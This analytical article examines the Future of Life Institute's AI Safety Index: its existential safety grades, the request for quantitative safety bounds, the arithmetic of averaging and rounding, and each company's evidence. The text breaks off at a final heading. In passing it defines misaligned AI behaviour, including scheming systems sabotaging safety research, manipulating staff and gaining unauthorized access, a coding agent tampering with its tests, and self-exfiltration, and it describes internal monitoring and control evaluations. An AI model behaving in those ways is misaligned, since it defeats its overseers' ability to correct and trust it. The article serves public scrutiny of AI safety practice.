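# How the AI Safety Index grades existential safety and asks for quantitative safety bounds

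## The AI Safety Index and its existential safety grades

The AI Safety Index is a report card for companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. It is published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technologies and campaigns on AI through policy advocacy, grants and public appeals. About twice a year, FLI's staff collect evidence on what each company does about safety and pass it to a panel of outside reviewers, most of them university researchers. The reviewers give US letter grades from A+ to F.

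The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants the grades to put pressure on the companies. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) argues that competition often rewards profit over safety, and that visible, comparable grades can create reputational pressure to favor safety. When the *AI Safety Index* (2024) launched, Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who chairs FLI, said he wanted the public to have a clear picture of where the companies stand.

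The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published four editions of the index. The first, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), came out on December 11, 2024, and covered six companies. The Summer 2025 and Winter 2025 editions followed in July and December 2025. The most recent edition, Summer 2026, is *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July 2026 and uses evidence FLI gathered up to June 3. It covers nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based in the United States or belong to American groups; Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese; and Mistral is European. FLI picks companies mainly for having the most capable models, but it also wants at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

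The Index grades each company in six domains, and FLI averages these grades into an overall grade. Two of the domains cover existing models. Risk assessment covers the tests a company runs on its flagship models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. Current harms covers those models' scores on safety benchmarks and, since Summer 2026, real incidents and military use. The safety frameworks domain grades a company's published policy on which safeguards it will require once a model reaches a given level of danger. Governance and accountability covers legal structure and whistleblower protection, and information sharing covers openness and conduct toward regulators. The sixth domain is existential safety.

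### The terms

An existential risk usually means a threat to humanity's survival or a threat to permanently ruin its prospects. FLI defines the existential safety domain more narrowly, as companies' preparedness for "extreme risks from future AI systems that could match or exceed human capabilities." Reviewers therefore have to judge plans, research and precautions for systems that the company has not built yet, whereas they can look up a model's benchmark scores when grading current harms.

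Those future systems are called artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence in all areas. Definitions vary. For example, Google DeepMind's safety team, in a research agenda that FLI summarizes for its reviewers, sets the threshold at roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Superintelligence is AI well beyond the best human experts in nearly every field. FLI often writes "AGI/superintelligence" because it holds the companies to the same duty for both. The companies say they are trying to build such systems, and many expect to succeed within two to five years, so FLI thinks they owe the public an account of how they will keep the systems safe.

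The domain is mainly concerned with two easily confused failures, misalignment and a form of it called "scheming." An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. For example, a coding agent is misaligned in a small way if it learns to tamper with its program's tests because its training rewarded passing them. The reviewers worry more about scheming, where a system appears to share its developers' aims while it works toward others. FLI's material for reviewers lists what a scheming system inside a company might attempt, including gaining access it should not have, sabotaging safety research and manipulating staff.

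Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It usually results from misalignment, but a misaligned system is still under control if its developers can switch it off. According to Meta's safety framework, AI systems might acquire resources on their own or copy themselves out of the company's computers. People might also lose control more slowly, by relying on AI so heavily that they lose the skill to oversee it.

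Safety work likewise includes both alignment research, which tries to give systems the right aims, and control measures, such as monitoring an AI agent's actions or requiring human approval for them, which are meant to prevent harm even where alignment has failed. Both ideas also appear outside FLI. The Chinese government's September 2025 AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 calls for strict prevention of loss-of-control risks that could threaten humanity's survival, and Anthropic's compliance framework has a section on "sabotage and loss of control."

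### The grades across four editions

The table gives every existential safety grade FLI has published. The Summer 2025 column comes from that edition's web page, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). A dash means the edition did not include the company.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | D- | F | D | D+ |
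| Google DeepMind | D | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | F | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |
| *Reviewers on the panel* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| *Indicators in the whole Index* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

That makes thirty grades, and nineteen of them are F. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold the other eleven, none of which is higher than D+. (FLI's list of key findings for Summer 2026 states that no company exceeds C-. This is true but loose, since the grade table in the same report has nothing above D+.)

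The grades in a row are only roughly comparable because both the companies and the reviewers changed between editions. FLI added DeepSeek in Summer 2025, Alibaba Cloud in Winter 2025 and Mistral in Summer 2026, and Zhipu AI changed its name to Z.ai. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four panels, but other reviewers have not, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, who took part only in 2024. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and FLI keeps individual marks confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company's grade changed because of something the company did or because different people graded it.

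The indicators have also changed between editions. An indicator is a set of facts about each company that FLI collects under a domain and shows to the reviewers; it does not get its own grade. In 2024 the domain was called "Existential Safety Strategy," and the Index as a whole had more indicators than in any later edition. The three editions from Summer 2025 on list the same four indicators for existential safety: the company's strategy, its monitoring and control of AI systems used internally, its published safety research, and its support for safety researchers elsewhere. The two indicators that FLI added in Summer 2026 are both in the current harms domain.

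The last three columns are therefore more comparable with one another than with the first, but even among them a single step, such as Anthropic's from D to D+, is too small to treat as progress. OpenAI's rise from F to D+ within a year is larger, but the grading panel was not the same in Summer 2025 and Summer 2026. Throughout, no grade has been higher than D+, and every company except Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has received only Fs.

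### Higher grades elsewhere

The same companies do better in the rest of the Index. In Summer 2026 Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, a B for governance and accountability, and a B- for both safety frameworks and current harms. Its D+ in existential safety was a full letter below its next-lowest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B- for information sharing and a C+ for risk assessment. Meta's F in existential safety was its only F. Existential safety is the lowest grade, or tied for the lowest, for each of the nine companies.

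On FLI's grade-point scale, where a C is worth 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, the nine published letter grades for existential safety average roughly 0.4. The next-weakest domain, governance and accountability, averages just under 1.0, and the strongest, information sharing, averages about 1.6.

Existential safety did not stand out this way in 2024, when Google DeepMind's grade for its safety framework (D-) was lower than its grade for existential safety (D), and OpenAI had a D- in both. Since then the leading companies' other grades have mostly risen. Between 2024 and Summer 2026, Anthropic went from D+ to B- on safety frameworks, OpenAI from D- to C+, and Google DeepMind from D- to C. All three gained even more in the domain that covers transparency. On existential safety, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had the same grades in Summer 2026 as in 2024, and OpenAI rose two steps, from D- to D+. The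 caution about changing panels and indicators applies here too, but it would be odd if those changes had happened to raise grades in nearly every domain but this one.

### Two ways to read a D+

One explanation is that the companies have no adequate plan. The reviewers who have spoken in public hold this view. Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, said in 2024 that it was horrifying that companies whose own leaders predict AI could end humanity have no strategy to prevent it. The Future of Life Institute has treated the gap as one that companies could start to close. In Summer 2025 it published a list of ways to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort." It advised all companies to publish a first concrete plan, "however imperfect," for controlling the AGI they intend to build.

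The other explanation is that FLI set a test no company could do well on. The evidence given to the Summer 2026 reviewers includes a column for quantitative bounds, meaning stated upper limits on the probability that control or alignment fails, and FLI found none for any company. According to a 2024 report by FLI, Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, said that none of the companies' safety work provides a quantitative guarantee. He added that no such guarantee seems possible for giant black boxes trained on vast quantities of data. A year later, in a comment for the Winter 2025 page of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), he asked for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he gives as the requirement for nuclear reactors.

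There are also doubts about the impartiality of the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that FLI has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which ranked last overall, complained to Axios that the Index penalizes companies whose models anyone may download and adapt.

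The two explanations can both be true. If Russell is right that nobody can produce a guarantee for AI of the present kind, the companies' lack of one is still important if the danger is as great as he believes. But a low grade would then be little evidence of how hard a company had tried, and the only way to get a high one might be to build AI differently or not at all. If a rough plan would have been enough for a better grade, as FLI's advice in 2025 implies, then the companies have had several chances to write one, and their grades reflect a choice. A regulator or investor would respond quite differently depending on whether the low grades reflect how these particular companies behave or how FLI set the test.

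## What the grading sheet asks for

The low grades could reflect the companies or the test, depending partly on what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked its reviewers to judge. FLI's staff write a grading sheet for each domain, with the evidence on every company and a one-line description of each letter grade. The existential safety sheet in the Summer 2026 report is eleven pages long. It opens with a summary of Chinese policy, continues with the evidence for the domain's four indicators, and ends with a row of blank boxes where the reviewer enters one grade per company.

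Reviewers have no legal minimum to grade existential safety against, so they rely on FLI's definitions and their own judgment. In the sheet for safety frameworks, FLI compares each company's policy with the matching parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The existential safety sheet has no such column. FLI notes that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover existential risk strategy, although the EU code lists loss of control among the risks that companies must always consider.

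### The four indicators

The strategy indicator is the longest. FLI uses it to check whether each company has published a comprehensive, concrete strategy for managing catastrophic risks from AGI or superintelligence.

The grading sheet's technical demands are the hardest to meet. Companies should "ideally" have detailed agendas that are "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems," and to do so "very soon." They should be able to show that they would detect a misaligned system and could reliably keep it from escaping human control. They should also have decided in advance how to respond to serious warning signs of misalignment.

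FLI also expects a plan for the period when AI matches or overtakes people in critical fields. The plan should include clear criteria for halting development or deployment and a roadmap for cyber-defenses that could withstand terrorist groups and well-funded states. The company should have those defenses before anyone develops critically dangerous systems.

The remaining demands concern what happens after AGI exists. Companies should explain how they would govern it, or how society would control it. They need protocols to stop insiders from using a superintelligent system to seize political power. They should also explain how they would prevent extreme concentrations of power and share the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment. A company that had solved alignment would still have to answer these questions, because an insider could use a perfectly obedient system to carry out a coup.

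FLI's staff look for strategies in official documents, research papers and blog posts, and they note whether a company's leaders declared a strategy or its safety researchers merely proposed one. They mention safety frameworks only briefly, because those have their own domain, and they leave out documents that mainly advise governments or other outsiders. (The last rule is not airtight. FLI's key findings for Summer 2026 list OpenAI's call for new governance institutions among the constructive attempts at existential safety.)

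The second indicator, internal monitoring and control, covers AI systems that a company's own staff use, often before the public can. FLI worries about this stage because this is usually when a highly capable system first works on long tasks in contact with the outside world. FLI looks for concrete plans linked to specific levels of capability, published methods for control evaluations, and procedures for investigating possible scheming. A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold against a model that was deliberately trying to get around them. General statements about monitoring do not count, and neither does research on monitoring unless the company states whether and how it will use the results.

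The Future of Life Institute (FLI) measures technical safety research by counting publications. The list includes work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and tests for dangerous abilities. It leaves out research on making models more capable, papers on hallucinations, and model cards, the documents companies publish alongside a new model. Zach Stein-Perlman compiled most of the list for AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks companies' safety practices, and FLI extended it to May 31, 2026. A count gives a short, minor paper the same weight as a major one. In the index's first edition, FLI called the quantity of publications "a crude measurement."

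The last indicator covers whether a company supports outside safety researchers with mentoring, money or deep access to its models. Deep access means more than an ordinary customer gets, such as a version of a model without its safety training, or an employee's permissions. FLI treats releasing a model's weights for anyone to download as deep access in practice. Mistral gets credit here for its openness, though it complained that the Index penalizes open models.

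### The column for quantitative bounds

FLI presents the evidence on strategy in a table with a row for each company. One column summarizes the company's strategy. The next column is headed "Quantitative Safety Plan (Quantitative bounds on control/alignment failure risk)." In that column, FLI reports finding no public plan of this kind for any of the nine companies.

An upper limit on the probability of failure is useful only with a definition of the failure, a period of time and a list of assumptions. To take an invented example, a company might state that the chance of its model copying itself off the company's computers within a year is below one in 10,000, provided nobody steals the model first. Outsiders could then examine the argument behind the figure and compare the risk with others that society accepts. A best guess is weaker, because someone who puts the chance of failure at 10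 percent has not ruled out that it is really 30 percent.

None of the demands in the strategy indicator includes a number, so the request for bounds comes only from the column's heading and one line of the grading scale. FLI does not specify how low a bound should be, which failures it should cover or what evidence would support it. Russell's figure of one in a hundred million per year is his own standard and does not appear in the sheet. The entries refer only to public plans, so they don't show whether a company has calculated a bound privately.

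### The grading scale

The Future of Life Institute ends the sheet with a one-line description of each letter grade to help reviewers grade consistently. Reviewers can add a plus or a minus.

| Grade | Description in Summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| A | "Comprehensive, evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards," plus research plans for alignment and for preventing loss of control |
| B | "Strong strategy," with clear alignment objectives and "technical pathways likely to prevent catastrophic risks" |
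| C | "Basic strategy," with general preparedness and a focus on research, but "limited technical or measurable safeguards" |
| D | "Weak strategy," with vague or incomplete plans for alignment and control and "minimal evidence of technical rigor" |
| F | "No credible strategy"; the company lacks safeguards or adds to catastrophic risk |

The word "quantitative" appears only in the line for an A. Read literally, the scale rules out only an A for a company without a quantitative safety bound. Such a company could still get a B+, six steps above the best grade so far. A C requires only a basic strategy, and the company's measurable safeguards may be limited. A D means that the reviewer found the company's plans vague or incomplete, and a missing bound is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

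An A may not require a bound. A "quantitative safeguard" could be a monitoring system that catches 99 percent of the attacks in a company's tests. That figure would measure one safeguard, but it would not limit the risk that control fails, because a real attack might not resemble the tested ones. FLI does not explain how the safeguards in the A line relate to the bounds in the column, and a reviewer who has just read nine identical entries about missing bounds will probably take the two to mean the same thing. A bound alone would not secure an A, since the strategy must also be comprehensive and rest on evidence.

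The B line does not mention a bound, but lacking one could still make a B harder to get. This is the only line that requires a forecast, because the reviewer must believe that the company's technical approach is likely to prevent catastrophe. A good research agenda might convince some reviewers. Others, perhaps including Russell, might ask how anyone could know that a plan is likely to work if the company cannot put a limit on the chance that it fails.

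The strategy indicator also refers to an agenda "highly likely" to solve alignment "very soon", which is more than the scale requires for a B and much more than it requires for a C. Since reviewers see both texts, one who graded by the indicator could give a D to a plan that another, using the scale, would call basic and give a C. FLI sets no fixed weights for the indicators and does not tell reviewers which text to follow when the two conflict.

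### How the wording changed

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has asked for quantitative safety guarantees since the first Index, but it has changed the wording of the request and where it appears in the grading sheet. In 2024, FLI reserved an A for "strong quantitative guarantees" against catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI. The sheet had no entry showing whether any company offered such guarantees. Its four indicators were the company's strategy for control or alignment, its goals for future AI systems, its safety research and its support for outside researchers.

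The entry first appeared in the Summer 2025 report, dated July 17, 2025. In that edition, the Future of Life Institute replaced the indicator on companies' goals with the one on internal monitoring and wrote the demands on strategy that it still uses. It also added a row labeled "Quantitative safety plan" above the summary of each company's strategy. In that row, it reported that none of the seven companies' strategies included the company's own "quantitative assessment of its likelihood of success."

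The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), the full report for Winter 2025, turned the row into a column and gave it its present heading about bounds. The new wording is harder to satisfy. In Summer 2025, a company could have filled the row by publishing a plan and estimating that it had a 70 percent chance of working. That estimate would not fill the column, which requires a limit on the risk.

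In the same edition FLI rewrote the grading scale, and there the top grade became easier to reach, at least on paper. "Strong quantitative guarantees" gave way to "quantitative safeguards." The Summer 2026 scale repeats the new version word for word. The two earlier scales were close to each other, but their lower grades differed in ways that may have mattered:

| Grade | 2024 | Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
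| A | Strong quantitative guarantees against catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI | The same |
| B | Strategy will "very likely" prevent those risks | The same |
| C | Strategy will "probably" prevent them | Strategy is "likely" to prevent them |
| D | Strategy "might" mitigate "some large risks" | Strategy "may" prevent catastrophic risks |
| F | No strategy, or one that is useless for existential safety | Strategy is "unlikely" to prevent catastrophic risks, or increases them |

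On both of these scales, a reviewer had to forecast whether a strategy would work. To give a C, a reviewer had to believe the company would probably prevent a catastrophe from superintelligent AI, a technology that does not exist yet. On the present scale, a C describes the plan's contents, which are basic and include only limited safeguards. Its grade descriptions do not mention superintelligence. In all four editions, though, omitting a number has formally ruled out only an A.

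The rewording also affects how grades compare across editions. In 2024, a strategy that might reduce some large risks earned a D. The bottom of the scale became harsher in Summer 2025, when a strategy that was unlikely to prevent catastrophe got an F. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all received lower grades in that edition, and OpenAI fell to an F. In Winter 2025, FLI made the bottom of the scale more lenient again. A poor strategy could now earn a D as "weak," and an F was for strategies that were not credible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both rose to a D, and Anthropic stayed at a D.

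Reviewers who took the wording seriously would be expected to produce this pattern, but it isn't proof that they did, because the panel changed too. Summer 2025 grades are still harder to compare with those in the two later editions, even though all three editions use the same four indicators. For example, OpenAI rose from F to D+ within a year, but the meaning of an F changed at the start of that rise.

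### Thresholds and bounds

The bounds in this column are limits on how likely a failure is, unlike the quantitative thresholds that FLI asks for in the safety frameworks domain, which are points at which a company must act. For example, a river authority might close a road whenever the water reaches four meters. The staff would know when to act, but nobody could work out from that rule how likely the dike is to fail this year.

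In the safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute looks for "if-then" rules of this kind. A company should first decide how much risk it will tolerate, then choose measurable signs that a model is becoming dangerous and attach a required safeguard to each. Under Meta's policy, for example, Meta rates a model's cyber risk as moderate or lower if the model scores below a set level on a basic suite of cybersecurity challenges, and gives it harder tests if it scores higher. Meta uses the score to decide what to do next, not as a probability that something will go wrong.

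xAI shows how far apart the two can be. FLI records that its policy sets a quantitative threshold for loss of control, the very subject of the bounds column. FLI nevertheless found no quantitative safety plan at xAI, and the two findings are consistent. A company can specify the test result at which it would worry about losing control without having any idea how likely that is to happen. (FLI also found that xAI had not linked this threshold to specific safeguards, so it was not much use as a threshold either.)

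Companies also publish figures for the size of a disaster. Anthropic's compliance framework counts as a systemic risk any single incident that kills more than 50 people or does a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures define which harms a policy covers but, again, don't give the probability of those harms.

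A risk tolerance is closer to a bound, because a company can express it as a probability. Russell's figure is a tolerance, since it is the risk he would accept. It would become a bound on a particular system only if someone showed that the system's risk was lower. The Future of Life Institute's web page for Winter 2025 includes both his demand for that proof and advice to Anthropic to adopt "quantitative risk-tied thresholds." The second request is far more modest. But to tie a test score to risk, Anthropic would still need at least a rough idea of how likely harm becomes when a model reaches that score, and that knowledge would also help establish a bound.

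Thresholds also matter for the existential safety grade. The strategy indicator calls for criteria for halting, and the monitoring indicator calls for plans linked to capability levels. A company could therefore improve its evidence in this domain considerably without estimating any probability. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute urged all companies to produce safeguards with "clear triggers, realistic thresholds," and either to present a credible plan for controlling AGI or to make clear that they do not intend to build it. In its Summer 2026 recommendations, the institute asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable or quantitative thresholds, but it did not ask any of the nine companies for a bound.

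## How reviewers' marks become one letter

FLI grades a company's existential safety by averaging several reviewers' marks and rounding down to a letter. The overall grade is an average of six such averages. Rounding hides the most detail at the bottom of the scale, where nearly all the existential safety grades are.

### From evidence to averages

For the Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute's staff searched public documents and, on April 20, emailed the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. The institute sent the finished grading sheets to its seven reviewers on June 3.

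Reviewers grade only some of the domains, according to their expertise. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute chose one group of reviewers for existential safety and another for current harms, and opened the other four domains to the whole panel. At least four reviewers graded each domain that year. The Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 reports give no minimum number of reviewers per domain.

Within a domain, each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts. A reviewer who cares mostly about strategy might fail a company that another would pass for its research. This choice matters a good deal in existential safety, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind outscored the others in Summer 2026 only through their research records and their support for outside researchers. FLI conceded in its Summer 2025 report that flexible weighting "may introduce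 inconsistencies."

FLI then converts the letters to numbers and averages the marks in each domain. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so existential safety counts for one sixth. In Summer 2025, for example, Anthropic's domain scores were 2.5, 2.8, 2.15, 1.0, 3.7 and 3.7. Their average is 2.64, the overall score that FLI published. The same calculation gives the published overall scores of the other six companies in that edition, so FLI averages the exact domain scores and not the rounded letters.

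FLI has occasionally adjusted the results itself. In 2024 it took one grade step off the transparency grade of companies that ignored its survey. It also told reviewers that it would add a third of a grade step to the averages of xAI and Zhipu AI because they were smaller and had weaker models, but it later dropped this bonus to keep the grading simple. The bonus would not have changed any letter in existential safety. xAI scored 0.35, and a third of a point more would have left it just short of a D-.

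### Rounding down

Whole letters are one point apart on FLI's scale, from 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus takes away 0.3, so the lowest passing grade, a D-, is worth 0.7.

The Future of Life Institute calls these values "grade boundaries" and does not explain how it grades an average that falls between two of them. The published scores show that a company gets the highest letter whose value its average reaches, however close the next one is. OpenAI's 2.31 was a C+ in Winter 2025, but its 2.28 was a C in Summer 2026, although 2.28 is much nearer to a C+ (2.3) than to a C (2.0). Alibaba Cloud's 0.98 is a D- on the institute's Winter 2025 page, and xAI's 0.65 in Summer 2026 is an F. Every score in the overall scorecards of the four editions fits this rule.

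A tiny change in score can therefore look important. The Summer 2026 scorecard has a downward arrow for OpenAI, whose score had fallen 0.03 points since the previous edition. Google DeepMind's score had fallen 0.07 points, but it has no arrow because its score was still above 2.0.

The rule matters most for an F, which covers every average from 0 up to 0.7, while no other letter covers a range wider than 0.4. Suppose four reviewers give a company D, D, F and F. The average is 0.5, so FLI publishes an F, which means no credible strategy, even though half of the reviewers thought the company had a weak one. One C and three Fs would also average 0.5. Three Ds and one F would average 0.75, and the company would get a D-.

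### The scores behind the letters

For the first two editions, FLI published the averages for each domain as well as the letters. These are the ones for existential safety:

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.57 (D+) | 1.00 (D) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.10 (D) | 0.77 (D-) |
| OpenAI | 0.93 (D-) | 0.67 (F) |
| xAI | 0.35 (F) | 0.23 (F) |
| Meta | 0.17 (F) | 0.33 (F) |
| Zhipu AI | 0 (F) | 0 (F) |
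| DeepSeek | – | 0 (F) |

OpenAI's score fell by 0.26 in Summer 2025, less than Google DeepMind's (0.33) or Anthropic's (0.57), although OpenAI's grade dropped to an F. Its score was much closer to Google DeepMind's, which earned a D-, than to that of any other company with an F. Meta's score nearly doubled, but its letter grade didn't change.

The decimals also narrow down the number of reviewers. xAI scored 0.23 in Summer 2025, and if every reviewer used the standard letters, no combination of two, four or five marks has that average. Three marks can produce it (one D- and two Fs), and so can six (two D-s and four Fs). The other companies' scores also fit three or six. Six would be the entire panel. Three seems more likely, since FLI matches reviewers to domains by expertise, but the scores don't rule out six.

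In either case, if one reviewer had marked OpenAI one step higher, its average would have risen from 0.67 to at least 0.72, and FLI would have published a D- instead of an F.

This kind of check is impossible for Summer 2026 because that report gives only letters for the domains. A D+ in existential safety could mean any average from 1.3 up to 1.7, and an F could mean that every reviewer failed the company or that most gave it a D-. The domain's average of roughly 0.4 is calculated from these letters, so it is a minimum, and the true figure could be almost 1.0.

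### The effect on overall grades

Existential safety counts for one sixth of a company's overall grade, so a full letter up or down in that domain moves the overall score by only about 0.17.

Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic's overall score would rise from 2.66, a C+, to about 2.9, a B-. Multiplying 2.66 by six domains gives a total of 15.96, of which the D+ in existential safety accounts for between 1.3 and 1.7. Subtracting that and dividing the rest by five gives the higher score. The table has the same calculation for all nine companies, with ranges that allow for the rounding of both the domain letters and the overall scores.

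| Company | Published overall, Summer 2026 | Overall without existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.85–2.94 (B-) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.39–2.48 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 2.15–2.22 (C) |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.44–1.59 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 0.91–1.06 (D- or D) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0.90–1.05 (D- or D) |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 0.63–0.79 (F or D-) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 0.42–0.57 (F) |
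| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | 0.25–0.40 (F) |

So the domain lowers Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades by one step each, and it may lower those of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI by a step too. Without it, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, might change places, but the rest of the ranking would stay the same.

xAI is the company with the most to gain from a slightly better mark. Raising its existential safety score to exactly 1.0, a D, would lift its overall score from 0.65 to somewhere between 0.70 and 0.82, depending on how low its present F is. That would turn its overall F into a D-. (There is one freak exception. If xAI's existential safety average is already a hair below 0.7 and FLI rounded its overall score up to 0.65, it would just miss.) xAI would then no longer be among the three companies with failing overall grades, which FLI lists as one each from the United States, China and Europe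 to argue that inadequate safety is a global problem.

If every reviewer had given Anthropic an F for existential safety, its overall score would have been between 2.37 and 2.45, which is still a C+. A reader who sees only the overall grade therefore can't tell whether Anthropic has a weak plan for superintelligence or none. An A in the domain would have raised Anthropic only to a B. Weighting the domains equally is defensible, since any other weights would need an argument about which dangers matter most, but it fits awkwardly with FLI's view that the industry's most consequential risks lie in existential safety.

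### What FLI keeps confidential

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its Summer 2025 page that it keeps individual marks confidential "to ensure candid assessment." This is a reasonable concern in a small field, where a professor's students may want jobs at the companies being graded. FLI quotes reviewers' comments without names or the accompanying marks. For Summer 2026, it has also not published how many people graded existential safety, who they were, how far apart their marks were, or any measure of their agreement.

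As a result, nobody outside FLI can recalculate a Summer 2026 domain grade. Readers also can't tell whether the reviewers agreed or the grade is a compromise between opposite views. In Summer 2025, readers could tell that every reviewer had failed Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, because both companies scored 0. Meta's F in Summer 2026 might also be unanimous, or one reviewer might have given the company a C.

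A reader also cannot measure how much one severe or generous reviewer affects a grade. If only three people grade a domain, replacing one who gives an F with one who gives a C raises the average by 0.67, enough to turn a D- into a D+. One reviewer could easily account for a single-step difference between two companies or between two editions.

FLI could publish more about the marks without naming the reviewers. The number of reviewers per domain and the exact averages would help, and FLI used to publish the averages. The highest and lowest marks would help more, but with so few reviewers, some of whom have well-known opinions, readers would probably guess who gave which.

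### C- or D+?

Without the averages, readers also can't explain a mismatch in the Summer 2026 results. FLI writes that no company "exceeds C-" in existential safety, but the highest grade in its table is D+. The "exceeds C-" sentence appears in the full report, in FLI's two-page summary and on its web page for the edition. Anyone who read only that sentence would naturally assume that at least one company got a C-.

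FLI may have been describing the highest mark from any single reviewer. Or whoever wrote the sentence may have rounded to the nearest letter, which would make an average of 1.6 a C-. The full report's results contain a similar slip, where OpenAI's 2.28 is a C+ in the text and a C in the table. But the same passage gives Anthropic's 2.66 as a C+, when the nearest letter would be a B-, so rounding is not a very convincing explanation either.

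For OpenAI, the published score confirms the grade in the table. FLI publishes no score for existential safety, but the D+ is still the better figure to quote because it appears in both the main scorecard and the separate table for the domain.

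## What the companies had to show, and why they got D or F

The table shows the Summer 2026 grades for existential safety and summarizes the evidence that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave its reviewers. The last column counts technical safety papers from 2023 through May 2026.

| Company | Grade | Published plans for AGI | Monitoring of AI used internally | Help for outside researchers | Papers |
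|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | Research agendas, no explicit strategy | Goal of logging all critical AI development | Fellowships, mentors, API credits | 46 |
| OpenAI | D+ | Research agendas, no explicit strategy | Working monitor for coding agents | Mentors, API credits, $7.5 million grant | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | D | Research agendas, no explicit strategy | Extra safeguards if it judges the risk unacceptable | Mentors, research fund | 40 |
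| Meta | F | None, but its safety framework now covers loss of control | Promised reports on internal risk | Early model access for evaluators | 9 |
| Z.ai | F | None; says it has an unpublished strategy | Logging and live checks, described in FLI's survey | Open models | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | None | None found | Open models | 4 |
| xAI | F | None; early efforts, no recent progress | None found | None found | 0 |
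| DeepSeek | F | None | None found | Open models and training snapshots | 0 |
| Mistral | F | None | None found | Open models | 0 |

### Agendas without a strategy

For each of the three leaders, FLI wrote in nearly the same words that it had found no explicit strategy for ensuring that AGI stays aligned or under control, but that the company regularly updated its research and planning on the subject.

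Google DeepMind has the fullest agenda. In an April 2025 report, its safety team sorted the dangers of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and focused on the first two. To address misalignment, developers would try to give the model the right aims, then secure the system around it in case they failed. Before deployment, they would write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They might argue that the model is too weak to do the harm, or that their safeguards would catch an attempt.

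The research agenda is the closest thing to a strategy in the evidence, but it comes from safety researchers, not the company's leaders. It also leaves open what the company will do if the research fails or takes too long.

Anthropic's plans are spread over several documents. In 2023 the company described three possible futures, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target of 2027 for interpretability tools that reliably detect most problems in a model, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, proposed surrounding models with overlapping tests, which he called bumpers. The most concrete document is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In version 3.0, from February, Anthropic lists what any developer should be able to argue once AI can automate the work of top research teams, including that its models are unlikely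 to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic also says that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI. A reviewer who wanted a plan "highly likely" to work could reasonably have found this inadequate.

OpenAI has published a set of principles, including human control and several layers of defense, and explains how each guides its work. It also released a Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, six days before FLI stopped collecting evidence. FLI left the framework out of its entry on OpenAI's strategy. This probably had little effect on OpenAI's grade, because OpenAI (2026) presents the framework as an explanation of how its existing practices fit new laws.

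OpenAI had the most to show on monitoring. One of its strongest reasoning models reads the full record of the company's internal coding agents, including their written reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. Anthropic has so far set a goal of reaching an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for trouble. It recommends stricter measures to the whole industry, such as usage rules that bind even the chief executive, but does not promise to follow them alone. Google DeepMind promises safeguards such as monitoring a model's reasoning, but only if it judges the risk of internal use unacceptable without them.

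Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supply mentors to MATS, a training program for new safety researchers. Anthropic also runs a four-month fellowship, and OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. FLI reports that Google DeepMind distributes $5 million to $15 million a year.

### The companies with an F

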